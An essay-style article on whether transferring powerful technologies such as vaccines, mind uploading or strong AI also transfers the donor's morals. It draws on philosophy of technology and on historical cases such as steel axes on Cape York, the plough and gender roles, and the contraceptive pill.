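# Value lock-in through technology transfer: whether giving a society powerful tools also gives it the giver's morals

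## The question and the argument for holding back

Value lock-in through technology transfer is the possibility that a society which accepts powerful tools from another also adopts the moral outlook of the people who made them, and cannot later abandon it. The question is partly historical, since peoples have adopted foreign tools for as long as there has been trade, but it also concerns technologies that are still arriving or not yet built. If transferring tools also transfers morals, a giver that respects the people it wants to help may have a reason to withhold its tools.

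Suppose a technologically advanced society meets a society of one million people who farm, work metal, and have their own law, religion and ideas about what children owe their parents. The smaller society has no engines and no germ theory of disease. The newcomers mean well, and could offer vaccines, gene editing (changing chosen stretches of DNA in living cells), mind uploading or strong AI. Suppose also that 40,000 children are born in the smaller society each year and nearly half die before they grow up, as was common among farming peoples before modern medicine. If vaccines could prevent a quarter of those deaths, withholding them would mean nearly 5,000 more children dying every year.

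Technology transfer means moving a tool, with the knowledge and upkeep it needs, from one society to another. The knowledge and upkeep are usually the harder part. A crate of vaccine spoils without cold storage, and it needs people who know whom to inject and when; a strong AI needs chips, electricity and somebody to repair both. The society that gives is the donor and the society that receives is the recipient, whether or not anyone pays. Aid is help that a donor gives for the recipient's benefit, and it may consist of grain or silver, with no tool involved, while a good deal of technology transfer is ordinary commerce. Uplift is more drastic: deliberately raising a society's technological power far above what it has reached itself. A vaccination programme would hardly count, and a gift of strong AI certainly would. ("Biological uplift", a relative of the term, means raising the intelligence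 of another species.)

A mind upload is a working copy of a person's mind run on a computer. Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First*, an early exploration of the idea, supposes that an upload would go mad without some connection to the world. With even crude eyes, ears and fingers, it could earn a living writing novels or doing mathematics. Some people would doubt that it felt anything, but it would have to behave exactly as if it did. Strong AI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Writers on the long-run future mostly use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to mean much the same thing.

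### Where the question comes from

The worry has several sources. One is development ethics, which asks what development is for, who should bear its burdens and who should decide. Gasper's *Denis Goulet* (2011) describes Goulet, an American philosopher, as the field's leading proponent in English. Goulet's book *The uncertain promise* treats technology as both a bearer and a destroyer of values. In *New Modernities*, Jasanoff (2002) criticized the tendency in policy circles to treat "development" itself as a value-neutral idea. *From Technology Transfer to Intercultural Development* grew out of conversations with South African scholars and practitioners, after an earlier book on norms for technology had not considered cultural differences.

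The best-known rule for holding back is the Prime Directive of *Star Trek*. Centauri Dreams' *Toward a New ‘Prime Directive’* (2012) describes it as a right to "normal" cultural evolution without superior knowledge or technology from outside. Stories of uplift can end well or badly. In one described on the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, a stranded outsider improves the inhabitants of a kingdom and sets off a civil war over who gets the improvements. Such a war could start without any change in anyone's morals. In 2013, members of the rationalist community, an online group focused on reasoning and AI, argued over whether a donor could supply technology without absorbing the recipient into its own culture.

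The concern with permanence comes from longtermists, who hold that the effects of present choices on the far future matter a great deal morally. *What is lock-in* traces that idea through the work of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill. None of these traditions contains the whole argument for holding back, so the version below is a reconstruction from all of them.

### Five premises and a conclusion

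1. Adopting new tools changes a society's moral beliefs or practices.
2. Powerful tools push those beliefs and practices towards the values of the people who designed them.
3. Some tools make the change permanent.
4. The recipient's own trajectory, meaning the course its values would take by its own deliberation and choices, is worth preserving.
5. Withholding the tools preserves that trajectory better than any way of giving them would, and at an acceptable cost.

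Therefore the donor should withhold the tools.

Premises 1 to 3 are factual claims about what would happen to the recipient's morals, and they leave open whether the change would be good. If the million people keep slaves and the donor does not, somebody could accept all three premises and gladly hand over the tools, hoping for the very result that the argument is meant to prevent. Premise 4 is moral. Premise 5 is partly factual and partly moral, because it combines a comparison of the likely results of different policies with a judgment that some losses are worth accepting. In the case of vaccines, those losses include the 5,000 children.

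The argument must also be made separately for each tool, because premise 3 covers only *some* tools. Vaccines might alter the recipient's morals a little, since parents who expect their children to live may change their views on how many to have. But a vaccine doesn't prevent a later generation from changing those views again. Anyone who wants to withhold vaccines on these grounds needs a further claim, such as that accepting vaccines leads to accepting the other tools. Tools are more worrying in combination. Strong AI might shape the ruling council's opinions for a generation, and uploading might then keep that same council in office for good.

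### What each premise asks one to believe

Premise 1 describes what is usually called techno-moral change, a change in moral beliefs or practices that a technology helps to bring about. A weak version of the premise is hard to deny. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observe in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that new technologies make some outcomes more likely and rule others out, so any technology in large-scale use shifts the balance of possible outcomes. This falls short of the full premise, because a shift in outcomes need not change anyone's morals. An irrigation canal changes what a village can grow, but the villagers may keep the same beliefs about theft and marriage.

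With uploading, new options lead more directly to new morals. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that many moral intuitions and practices rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. The recipient society's law of inheritance, for example, assumes that the old die. Once a chief has uploaded, the heirs will have to decide whether they inherit anything, without a custom to guide them.

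Premise 2 adds a direction to the change, so it helps to distinguish two kinds of techno-moral change. Designer transmission moves the recipient towards values the tool's makers hold or built in. Tool-induced change would follow from using the tool whoever had designed it. Suppose two donors each give the same kind of tool to an identical society of one million people. One donor prizes individual choice above nearly everything, and the other prizes obedience to elders. The change is tool-induced if both societies end up with the same morals, and it is designer transmission if each moves towards its own donor's values.

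Two vaccination programmes from different donors would probably produce much the same result, at least if the donors kept their opinions out of the clinic, but two strong AIs might not. A young woman who asked whether to marry the man her parents had chosen could get opposite advice from the two systems, and so could every other young woman who asked. Gabriel and Ghazavi think that designers can load a richer set of values into AI systems than into simpler artefacts, partly because AI systems have a freedom of action that a hammer lacks. It makes much more sense to ask whether an AI is compassionate, meaning how it would behave across a range of circumstances, than to ask this of a pencil. So the premise looks strongest for strong AI and weakest for vaccines.

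The difficulty remains even if the donor means well. Gabriel and Ghazavi raise the possibility that a whole society is in moral error, and ask how it could keep its blind spots out of the systems it designs. A donor in that position would export its mistakes along with its insights, without being able to tell them apart.

Permanence is the boldest of the factual claims. Values have always shifted, in part because people die and their successors disagree with them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, argues that advanced technology could remove this source of change. An uploaded ruler would never have to die. An AI with the goal of enforcing a constitution could do so indefinitely, using stored copies of the original system to check that its successors had not strayed. Value lock-in is, roughly, an event after which far fewer value systems have a real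 chance of guiding a society in the long run. It can be permanent even if it could be undone, because those in power might be able to change course but never do so. Forethought counts such cases among the central examples of lock-in.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed set of values and pursue it for at least millions of years, which is a much weaker claim than that this is likely. *Weak point in "most important century"* names lock-in as one of the weakest points in Cold Takes' own long argument that this century could settle the long-run future, and calls the earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". For the million farmers, though, even a modest probability may be enough to matter, since their descendants could not correct a permanent mistake.

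The moral premise depends on the word "own". If the recipient learned smelting from a neighbouring people three centuries ago, its present course is already partly a foreign gift, and it is not obvious why the next gift should count differently. Because the premise protects a trajectory rather than a set of customs, it also protects changes a people makes when left to itself, such as abandoning its religion or overturning its law. Most people would grant that the trajectory has some value, but the argument works only if that value outweighs whatever the tools would have done for people alive now.

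Premise 5 is logically the most demanding because of the word "any". To defeat it, a critic needs only one way of giving that leaves the recipient at least as free to choose its course as withholding would. The donor might offer vaccines but not AI, or teach the recipient to build its own systems and train them on its own judgements. The donor might also wait. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) warns that fast development may produce extremely powerful tools before a society has had a chance to work out how best to use them. A donor who accepted this warning would have a reason to delay a gift, but not a reason to withhold it forever.

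### If tools change morals but carry no one's values

The argument depends on the claim about designers more than its place in the list suggests. If that claim is false but the first premise is true, tools change morals in ways that don't depend on who made them. Uploading could be an example. Software is easy to copy, so people willing to make many copies of themselves would soon outnumber people who were not, and their beliefs about family, work and death would become the common view, even if no designer intended it. The recipient would have come under the same pressure if it had invented uploading itself five hundred years later.

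In that case the donor has sped up a change rather than imposed its own morals. The remaining complaint is about timing and consent. The recipient goes through centuries of moral upheaval in a decade or two, without the laws and habits it might have built up on the way, and if the change is permanent, it can't try again. Left alone, it might never have invented uploading, or might have invented it and banned it.

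These are serious objections to suddenly giving a village an uploading machine, but much weaker objections to going slowly, explaining what the machine is likely to do, and accepting a refusal. Giving the recipient time to prepare also answers the complaint about haste. It doesn't answer the complaint that a tool carries somebody else's values, because the donor will still have designed the tool, however long it waits to hand it over.

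## In what sense a tool can carry values

The neutrality thesis holds that only users carry values, and so denies that tools push people towards their designers' values. Someone can use a knife to peel an orange for a starving man or to kill him, and on this view that person deserves all the credit or blame. If the thesis is true, a donor does not pass on its morals by handing over a tool, and premise 2 is false.

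### The case for neutrality

The fullest defence of the view that tools are value-neutral is Joseph Pitt's chapter in Kroes and Verbeek's collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014). Pitt, an American philosopher, takes the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill" for his title, but his position is more qualified. He accepts that people build things with ends in mind, but denies that the things themselves contain those ends. He defines a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. On this view, a bridge cannot hold values because it cannot endorse anything or act, so if its architect was racist, the racism is the architect's and not the bridge's.

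Pitt also challenges anyone who disagrees to find the racism in the plans of a supposedly racist overpass. The most likely place is the figure for the clearance above the road, but the plans also give the depth of the roadbed, and nobody thinks that depth is a value. Looking at the finished bridge doesn't help either, since it is brick and stone. A critic may still reply that the engineers made value judgements while designing it, for instance when they traded safety against cost. Pitt accepts this but finds it trivial, because every human decision involves value judgements.

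A person could agree with all of this and still think that guns change a neighbourhood. The strongest form of the neutrality thesis is therefore compatible with premise 1 and contradicts only premise 2.

In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller argues that Pitt confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can see it. Many city benches have bars that divide them into single seats so that homeless people cannot lie down, and most passers-by never notice. Miller also proposes a test for such values. If a thing needs certain physical features to perform a value-laden function well, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features, then the thing embodies that value. The last condition is hard to meet, even for the bench, because the bars also serve as armrests that help old people stand up.

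His answer to the charge of triviality matters more for technology transfer. A council can reverse a decision at its next meeting, but a concrete structure is harder to change. The builders of the New York subway could have planned for wheelchairs, whereas making the system accessible now would mean digging much of it up. A recipient may likewise have to live with a donor's judgements long after the donor has changed its mind.

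Part of the dispute is over what it means for values to be "in" a tool. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, point out that hardly anyone except Pitt takes the word literally. On their reading, the neutrality thesis means that a design by itself gives no reason to expect results that fit any particular value. To refute it, a critic must show that a design makes such results likely. This reading is more useful than the literal one because the million farmers need to know what is likely to happen to them, whether or not values reside in steel.

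### Bridges, dikes and ultrasound

The best-known case against neutrality comes from Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Robert Moses, who planned New York's parkways, supposedly set the overpasses on Long Island too low for buses to pass beneath them. Black New Yorkers who depended on buses could then not easily reach the public beaches, even though no official had forbidden them to go. In 1999 Joerges, and separately Woolgar and Cooper, disputed the history. It is unclear whether Moses chose the heights out of racism, and whether the bridges really kept bus passengers from the beaches. Philosophers mostly still use the story as a thought experiment, which is legitimate because a planner could build such a bridge. But premise 2 is a claim about what usually happens, and a thought experiment cannot show how often designers succeed in building their morals into things.

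Van de Poel and Kroes, writing in the same collection as Pitt, propose that a thing embodies a value only when its designers meant it to serve that value and the features they gave it can do so. Engineers build a sea dike to keep people safe from floods, and a sound dike can do that, so it embodies safety. A bread knife may help to keep somebody healthy, but it does not embody health, because its designers did not make it for that purpose. A badly made pacemaker does not embody the value its designers intended, because it cannot save lives. On this account, the value a thing embodies is separate from how people use it, so a speed bump on a racetrack still embodies traffic safety, though drivers there treat it as a test of skill.

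This gives a decent answer to Pitt's question about the plans. The clearance embodies a value, unlike the depth of the roadbed, because in Winner's version Moses chose the clearance for a racist purpose and it served that purpose. But the account is of limited help to anyone defending premise 2, because a tool can embody a value without changing anyone's values. A new sea dike embodies one of its makers' values, for example, but the farmers behind it already wanted not to drown.

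A tool can also change moral practice in ways its makers did not intend. Peter-Paul Verbeek's mediation theory holds that a tool in use helps shape what people perceive and do, and therefore their moral decisions, without being a moral agent itself. His main example is ultrasound in pregnancy. A scan provides measurements that bear on the foetus's health, such as the thickness of the fold at the nape of the neck. Parents come to see the expected child as a possible patient, and where abortion is available they have to choose whether to have this child. Even refusing the scan is now a decision. Verbeek argues that ultrasound dramatically changed the practice of abortion, although nobody developed it for that purpose.

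Martin Peterson, another philosopher of technology, objected that a mountain also affects what climbers decide, and nobody thinks it has intentions. Miller worries that mediation theory depends on how people experience a tool, which varies. Verbeek wrote that a gun makes its holder a potential gunman. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew he would eventually fire it.

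The ultrasound example withstands this objection better than the gun example does, because the parents have a new decision to make however they feel about it. Peterson offered his mountain example as a refutation, but it seems to describe this case rather well. The scanner produced tool-induced change, altering people's morals much as terrain alters a route, without moving them towards anyone's moral outlook in particular.

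### Four meanings of "carrying values"

People who say that a tool carries values may mean what its designers intended, what its defaults favour, what using it rewards, or what its upkeep requires. The two imaginary donors, one devoted to individual choice and the other to obedience, help to sort these meanings into designer transmission and tool-induced change.

A donor's intentions do not change a society's values on their own. A donor may hope that vaccines will make people less religious, but this hope has no effect unless something in the vaccine or the programme serves it. The purest form of designer transmission occurs when the design does serve the donor's intention and people's values change accordingly.

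A tool's defaults, meaning what it does unless somebody changes it, can pass on values that its designers never thought about. In Miller's example, early colour film reproduced pale skin well and dark skin badly, and laboratories adjusted their colours against a standard photograph of a white woman. The manufacturers had decided, perhaps without noticing, whose faces it was important to get right. Manufacturers with other customers would probably have made a different film, so the bias came from the designers. It becomes designer transmission only if users absorb the judgement, for example by coming to think of pale skin as normal. Users who only complain that the film is poor have kept their own values.

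Using a tool also rewards some habits over others. A family with a plough does better if it has long, straight fields and can feed an ox, and a society of such families may come to care more about who inherits land. Any plough would have this effect, whoever made it, so the change is tool-induced.

Upkeep is harder to classify. Radder (2009) emphasizes that a tool works only when people can embed it in a suitable environment, which may include spare parts, trained staff and a government able to pay for both. Winner's example was the atomic bomb, which in his view requires a strict chain of command in any state that owns one. Demands that would come with any version of a tool are tool-induced. But designers can often choose between a pump that the village smith can mend and one with sealed parts that only the donor can supply, and a donor that wants its neighbours dependent will prefer the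 sealed parts. Training complicates things further because instructors also share their opinions. What villagers learn from those opinions comes from contact with foreigners and is not evidence that the pump carries values, although a donor worried about its influence should pay attention to what its instructors say.

A hammer carries almost none of its donor's values, because the two donors would send nearly identical hammers. Owning one may encourage people to build in timber, and somebody has to forge replacement heads, but neither depends on what the donor thinks about elders.

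A vaccine is nearly as free of the giver's values. Its makers want children to live, and the farmers already want that too. A donor's values can enter through the programme that delivers the vaccine, for instance in whether nurses ask mothers or village heads for consent. The vaccine itself raises a new moral question, whichever donor supplies it. Many diseases stop spreading once enough people are immune, so a family that refuses puts its neighbours at some risk, and the neighbours may begin to say that families have a duty to vaccinate.

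A clock's makers can divide the day into equal hours or into hours that lengthen in summer with the daylight, and their choice reflects something about how they think people should live. But once a village has agreed on hours of either kind, people can be late, employers can pay by the hour, and punctuality can become a virtue. So most of a clock's moral effect probably comes from using clocks at all, rather than from the values of their makers.

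A chatbot is different because the two donors' systems could give the young woman opposite advice about her marriage. Swoboda and Lauwaert argue that Pitt's defence fails for AI agents because an agent, unlike a bridge, selects among options, and selecting requires some ranking of better and worse. They cite experiments in text-based games, where agents with a built-in model of morality behaved more ethically than agents without one. Pitt could reply that the machine still endorses nothing, but that hardly matters to the young woman, since the advice follows the ranking either way. A donor that supplies the updates could also change the advice later. Some of the effect would still be tool-induced, because people may consult their elders less once a machine answers at midnight, whatever advice it gives.

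### Six ways in which tools change morals

Premise 1 is better supported. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) describes six ways tools change what people believe and practise, but leaves open whether moral truth itself ever changes.

The simplest way a tool can carry values is by adding options. When telephones hung on walls, nobody could blame people for missing calls while they were out. Mobile phones let people answer anywhere, so someone who doesn't answer may now have to explain why.

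Tools also change the risks of a decision. By some estimates, effective contraception cut the yearly risk of pregnancy from upwards of 85 per cent to under 5 per cent. Sex outside marriage, once shameful, became widely accepted, and many people ignored the religious codes that still condemned it. The economist Marina Adshade traced how this also weakened the stigma on births outside marriage. Some people who took advantage of the new norm used no contraception, or it failed, and the stigma faded as such births grew more common. Probably nobody intended this. Tools can also make a decision riskier. A girl in a strict religious community who breaks a rule among friends now runs the risk that one of them will record it on a phone.

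Technology can also change morals by creating new relationships. With modern transport and communications, a gay teenager in a conservative village can find people who do not think him sinful. Such contacts raise questions about what people owe each other, and people often answer by extending their ordinary rules to strangers. Robots may add relationships with things that aren't human. Danaher has argued that these can be valuable in the way human relationships are, but Sætra thinks that love for a robot would be deficient, resting on power and convenience.

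Tools change the burdens that people in existing relationships expect one another to bear. On one account, washing machines and prepared meals reduced housework so much that women could consider careers, and others soon expected them to have careers. On a rival account, washing machines raised the standard of cleanliness, so women washed more clothes. Danaher and Sætra take no side. Since the effects of even a familiar device are disputed, a donor has reason to be cautious about predicting what its gifts will do to the farmers' households.

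Tools can also shift power between people. The sociologist Stephen Barley studied how American car dealers changed once customers began to shop by internet and telephone. In the showroom, sellers knew the prices and often lied, and customers found it hard to leave. Sellers became more honest once customers could compare offers and hang up. Recording equipment can strengthen either a state or its citizens, since the state can use it for surveillance and citizens can film the police.

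Finally, a tool can change how people see things. Ultrasound did this directly, by supplying pictures. The mechanical clock did it less directly, by giving early physicists a model of the universe as a machine, and the computer by giving cognitive scientists a model of the mind. Sætra fears that people who live among robots will come to see humans as robot-like and irrationality as a fault to eliminate.

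Danaher and Sætra do not measure how much of any change the tool caused, but their illustrations make premise 1 hard to reject. The designers' own values play little part in these examples. Designers can influence which options people have and how much effort each takes, because they decide which buttons exist and which are hard to find. They can sometimes influence who has power, because they decide who can read the records. They have much less influence over standards, such as how clean a shirt should be.

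### New concepts and brain death

Hopster and Rueda (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, add that a technology's effect on morals depends partly on moral concepts. Their clearest example is brain death. A mechanical ventilator can keep a body going after the brain has stopped working, which preserves organs for transplant. Removing the heart from such a patient looks like killing if a person dies only when heart and breath stop, but like a donation from the dead if the patient died when the brain did. The machine is the same in both cases, so the moral difference comes from the concept of death. Hopster and Rueda call this second-order mediation, in which technology changes people's decisions, relationships or perceptions, and concepts then shape the moral results.

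Concepts can travel separately from machines. Japan had ventilators much like those in the United States, but it did not pass a law letting surgeons take organs from brain-dead donors until 1997. A giver that ships ventilators with its own medical textbooks also sends the concept of brain death, and the change that follows partly reflects the giver's morals. If it ships only the ventilators, the recipient's healers and priests will have to decide who is dead, and they may decide differently. A change that looks tool-induced may therefore include some designer transmission through the textbooks.

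### Goulet on what technology bears and destroys

In *The Uncertain Promise* (1977), Goulet called technology a bearer and a destroyer of values. He thought that modern Western technology brings more than the purposes of particular gadgets. It also brings a kind of rationality that trusts what people can break into parts, measure and test, along with a devotion to efficiency, a habit of treating life as a series of problems to solve, and a Promethean wish to master nature. These same attitudes destroy existing values. For example, a harvest festival that stops work for a week looks wasteful to anyone who has learned to count output per day.

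These attitudes seem to belong to a way of making and using tools that designers share and rarely notice, rather than to the designers' private morals. A devout engineer and an atheist would build tractors that rewarded much the same attitudes. Goulet also believed that developed societies let high technology subvert human ends at home, which would be odd if the technology simply expressed what those societies cared about. Yet he tied the attitudes to the West, so a tractor from a civilization that had industrialized differently might not carry them.

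When we compare donors, a value that all the available ones hold will look like a property of the tool. For example, a donor who prizes choice and a donor who prizes obedience have both industrialized, and both may value efficiency highly. Only historical cases, from the arrival of steel axes in Aboriginal Australia onwards, can show whether recipients took up such values.

### What premise 2 needs

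Refuting the neutrality thesis would not by itself establish premise 2. The premise also requires that the makers hold a value the recipient does not, that their design favour this value in a way other makers' designs would not, and that using the tool move the recipient's moral beliefs or practices towards it. Many of the standard examples fail the last condition. Drivers slow down for a speed bump to protect their axles, and they may care no more about children crossing the road than they did before. Years of slowing down might lead them to care more, but that claim would need evidence.

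The change must also last once recipients use the tool in their own way. Verbeek grants that people often relate to tools in ways the designers did not expect. A village that receives a clock with hours of equal length may still ring its bell at sunset.

The word "powerful" in the premise is also a poor guide to which tools carry values. Uploading would be among the most powerful gifts, yet most of its effect on morals might be tool-induced. A chatbot that gives marriage advice is much less powerful but more likely to carry its makers' morals. Premise 2 is more likely to be true if it claims only that tools which make moral decisions, or advise the people making them, tend to move their users towards the designers' values. Even that depends on whether people follow the advice and whether they come to believe it.

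## What happened when societies adopted foreign tools

History provides a partial test of premise 2, the claim that tools push their users towards the makers' values. The best-known case is steel axes in northern Australia.

### Steel axes on Cape York

The Yir Yoront were hunter-gatherers on the west coast of Cape York Peninsula, in far north Queensland. Lauriston Sharp, an American anthropologist, spent 29 months with them and their neighbours between 1933 and 1935, when they still held their own land inside a government reserve. Missionaries to the south were already handing out steel hatchets as wages, festival gifts and rewards to people they thought deserving. In *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians* (1952, reprinted 1960), Sharp argued that the hatchets were undermining the whole society.

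The Australian anthropologist John Taylor retraced the argument in *Of acts and axes* (1984). Only men made and owned stone axes, though women used them too. The stone came from quarries some 650 kilometres to the south, through a chain of trading partners who exchanged it for spears tipped with stingray spines. Much of the trading took place at large ceremonies. Older men controlled the supply, so a woman or a young man who wanted an axe had to borrow one from an older male relative, and each loan reminded them both of his higher rank.

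The missionaries gave steel hatchets to young men, women and even children. Older men, who distrusted the missions, often went without and had to borrow from juniors who had once borrowed from them. Trading partnerships lost much of their purpose, and men had fewer reasons to attend the ceremonies. People also had to deal with a new kind of "boss", a single European with authority over everybody, whatever their age, sex or kinship.

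Sharp expected their beliefs to give way as well. Yir Yoront myths assigned the things of the world to clans as totems, and the stone axe belonged to the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan. No myth accounted for the steel axe, which might belong to the same clan or to the Ghost clan, whose totems already included Europeans and many of their goods. Sharp thought so many new things were arriving that the myth-makers would fall behind and people would abandon their totemic beliefs entirely. He wrote that the steel axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system". He predicted anxiety, and perhaps more sorcery or apathy, and thought missionaries might then help build a new outlook.

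### Taylor's return

To check Sharp's account, Taylor began fieldwork in 1968 at Edward River, a mission that the Anglicans had founded in 1938. About 280 people lived there, many of them from the groups Sharp had studied. The baptism and marriage figures seemed to support Sharp. By 1967, when the state government took over the settlement, the chaplains had baptised some 270 people, and 25 of the 53 recognised couples had married in church.

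Taylor reports a different outcome in *Goods and Gods*. Church attendance had dropped dramatically soon after the takeover. Adults and children could recite their main totems without hesitation, and Taylor could match the totemic sites he mapped to Sharp's maps. Men still owned the axes, and women still had to borrow them.

People had extended their myths to include the newcomers. In one story, two brothers set fire to a huge grass hut full of sleeping people. Taylor thinks somebody had added a few sentences about who escaped. White people jumped out first and were not burnt, people who were slightly burnt became Chinese or of mixed descent, and those who were badly charred became the ancestors of other Aboriginal people and Torres Strait Islanders. In a newer myth, God tried to teach the old people to read and write, but they found it too hard. He took back the books and the guns and told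 them to keep their spears. When people talked about God, they often meant Poonchr, a figure from local myth who lived in the sky.

They also did not need a myth of their own for every import. When Taylor asked where the feral pig's sacred place was, a man told him there must be one somewhere and that it probably belonged to a white man.

Taylor traces Sharp's mistake to one piece of evidence. Sharp had listed more than 220 totems for a single clan of about 40 people and implied that the other clans had similar lists. Taylor calculated that the 26 clans would then have had around 5,000 totems in total, enough to cover practically everything and leave no room for European goods, but he could not find any other list nearly as long. He concluded that totems label events in the myths that justify each clan's claim to its land, so an object without a totem would not threaten anyone. Taylor attributed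 the distress Sharp saw to a short-lived problem in securing a regular supply of European goods. The people of Edward River solved it by inviting the Anglicans to set up a mission.

The refutation is limited because Taylor did not collect a new list from the clan that had given Sharp his 220 totems. He also decided not to study Kowanyama, an older and larger mission 65 kilometres away where many of the Yir Yoront lived. But Sharp's prediction applied equally to the neighbouring groups, and it failed among them.

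The missions changed a good deal. They forbade exposing corpses and insisted on immediate Christian burial. They also suppressed the violence that had accompanied grievances and accusations of sorcery. The settlement held its last big initiation ceremony in 1946, and people stopped performing rites to increase food species once the store supplied most of their food. Nearly all parents had their babies baptised, perhaps partly because the older rites for introducing newcomers to a place had often included splashing them with water. Marriage changed much less. By 1988 nobody had married in church for ten years, and couples still formed under much the same rules Sharp had described.

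Material goods also led to some changes, but hardly towards the beliefs of the people who supplied them. Families used to abandon a dead person's hut. When the government began to build prefabricated houses, which were too valuable to leave empty, people invented a ceremony to make a house fit to live in again after a death. It included songs and dances modelled on those of Torres Strait Islanders, as well as scenes from the old initiation rites.

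By 1988, Edward River also suffered from widespread alcohol abuse, frequent fighting that often ended in killings, and neglect of children and old people. Taylor doesn't address the causes, so his account is not evidence that imported tools were to blame. In his thesis he also tested a forecast implicit in government policy, that Edward River would become like a Queensland country town if it had the amenities and routines of one. That forecast was wrong too. People kept some of their fundamental values but came to depend on outside managers. For anyone who cares whether a society directs its own future, that dependence may be more worrying than a change in its myths.

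### The same axe in other hands

The collapse story spread anyway. The anthropologist Alfred Métraux repeated it as fact in *The Revolution of the Ax*, which was published nine years before Taylor reached Edward River. His South American cases are more useful because they show how much the effects of one tool can vary.

The ethnographer Allan Holmberg gave axes to some of the Siriono of eastern Bolivia, who had no stone tools. A man who had managed to cut one palm heart a day could now cut half a dozen. Within a year the owners of axes had plantations, bartered their surplus for game and began to settle down. They could also gather much more wild honey, which they brewed into mead. People without axes used drinking parties to insult and beat axe owners, and the band broke apart. By contrast, the Tupari of Mato Grosso in Brazil told another ethnographer that once they had axes, every man could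 feed his family and jealousy over food disappeared. The Chokleng of southern Brazil got their first axes by killing a party of white men, and then wounded or killed one another over them.

Holmberg's gift of axes was close to an experiment, although he had no similar band without axes for comparison. The axes changed how people worked, traded and quarrelled, but Métraux reports no sign that the Siriono moved closer to Holmberg's views of right and wrong.

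Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel's idea of "differential disruption" helps to explain the variation. In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (2022), they argue that a new tool raises different moral questions for different people, depending on who controls it, what expertise it takes and where they stand in society. Their examples include home pregnancy tests, which became available in the late 1970s. Some doctors worried that women would misread the results, while many prospective parents enjoyed finding out before their doctor did. Some women feared gossip and travelled to another town to buy a test.

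The three philosophers were writing about modern medicine, but their idea also fits the axes. On Cape York, steel axes threatened the standing of older men, which rested partly on their control of stone axes, and gave women and young men more freedom. No group among the Siriono had a similar monopoly, and quarrels arose there because axes were given out unevenly and mead was plentiful. A new tool is therefore likely to be most disruptive where an important group owes its position to the old one.

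How a donor distributes a tool can matter as much as the tool's design. The missionaries on Cape York gave hatchets to whoever they thought deserved one, regardless of age or sex. If they had given them only to older men, the same hatchets might have strengthened the old order. Here the donors' values affected the recipients through the choice of who received a hatchet, which the donors could have changed without altering the tool.

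### Ploughs and the place of women

Field studies like these can't show how large an effect is or how long it lasts. The economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tried to measure both for the plough in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013). They were testing Ester Boserup's earlier suggestion that the way men and women divided farm work led to lasting beliefs about where women belong. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with looking after small children, so where people ploughed, men did most of the farming and women worked at home. Men and women shared the work more evenly where people farmed with hoes and digging sticks.

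The economists used a database of pre-industrial societies to identify which peoples had traditionally ploughed, then used language to link those peoples to populations today. This gave them the share of each country's people whose ancestors had used the plough. With other differences held constant, women's participation in the labour force was about 15 percentage points lower in countries where everyone had such ancestors than in countries where no one did, and the share of firms with women among their owners was about 16 points lower.

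The causation could run the other way, since societies that already kept women at home might have found the plough more attractive. To address this, the economists used the land's suitability for different crops as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects plough use but should not affect gender roles in any other way. Wheat, barley and rye benefit from ploughing much more than sorghum and millet do, so people on wheat land had a reason to plough regardless of their views about women. The resulting estimates agreed in direction with the original correlation. The method fails if wheat land shaped gender roles in some other way, for example by supporting stronger states, and no statistical control can rule that out completely.

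Among children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, those with plough-using ancestors held less equal views about men and women than others born and raised in the same country. Both groups shared the same laws and job market, so the difference probably came from beliefs passed down in their families.

*Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022), which compares four cases of large moral change, describes the plough's effects as relatively small but highly robust. The effects remain after controls for income, religion, family structure and inheritance rules, and when Europe and its settler offshoots are excluded. They are small relative to everything else that shapes gender roles, but fifteen points is a large effect for a farm tool, especially one that most of these people's families gave up long ago.

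To explain the persistence, Hopster and colleagues suggest that the plough created a "moral niche", a setting in which some norms survive more easily than others. Households that left ploughing to men and housework to women produced more food, so the norm behind that division lasted and spread. Other customs then supported it. Plough societies were more likely to have dowries, which a bride's parents paid to the groom's family and which made daughters expensive.

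Nobody knows what these societies believed before they had ploughs, and some may have been herders who already treated women as inferior. The evidence therefore shows how societies that ploughed differed from those that did not, but not how any one society changed. It is still the best evidence for premise 1, because it measures beliefs and covers many societies. It does not support premise 2, because there is no sign that the makers of ploughs wanted women to stay at home, and ploughs would have been just as heavy if their makers had wanted the opposite.

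### The pill and the duelling pistol

The contraceptive pill seems to be better evidence for premise 2, because its backers had moral aims. Margaret Sanger, an American campaigner for birth control, wanted women to enjoy sex without risking pregnancy. In the 1950s her organisation and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick helped fund the research that led to the pill, which American regulators approved in 1960. Attitudes then changed roughly as Sanger had hoped. Hopster and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of Americans who judged sex before marriage "not wrong at all" rose from 29 per cent in the early 1970s to 55 per cent by the 2010s.

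But the pill may have helped along a change in values that was already under way. In *Understanding value change* (2022), van de Poel looks at the Netherlands, where the pill became available around 1963. The public norm was still strict, but private values had begun to shift. Such a norm can last for some time, because people may follow a rule they privately dislike if they think others approve of it. The pill made breaking the norm less risky, and as more people broke it, the norm began to change too.

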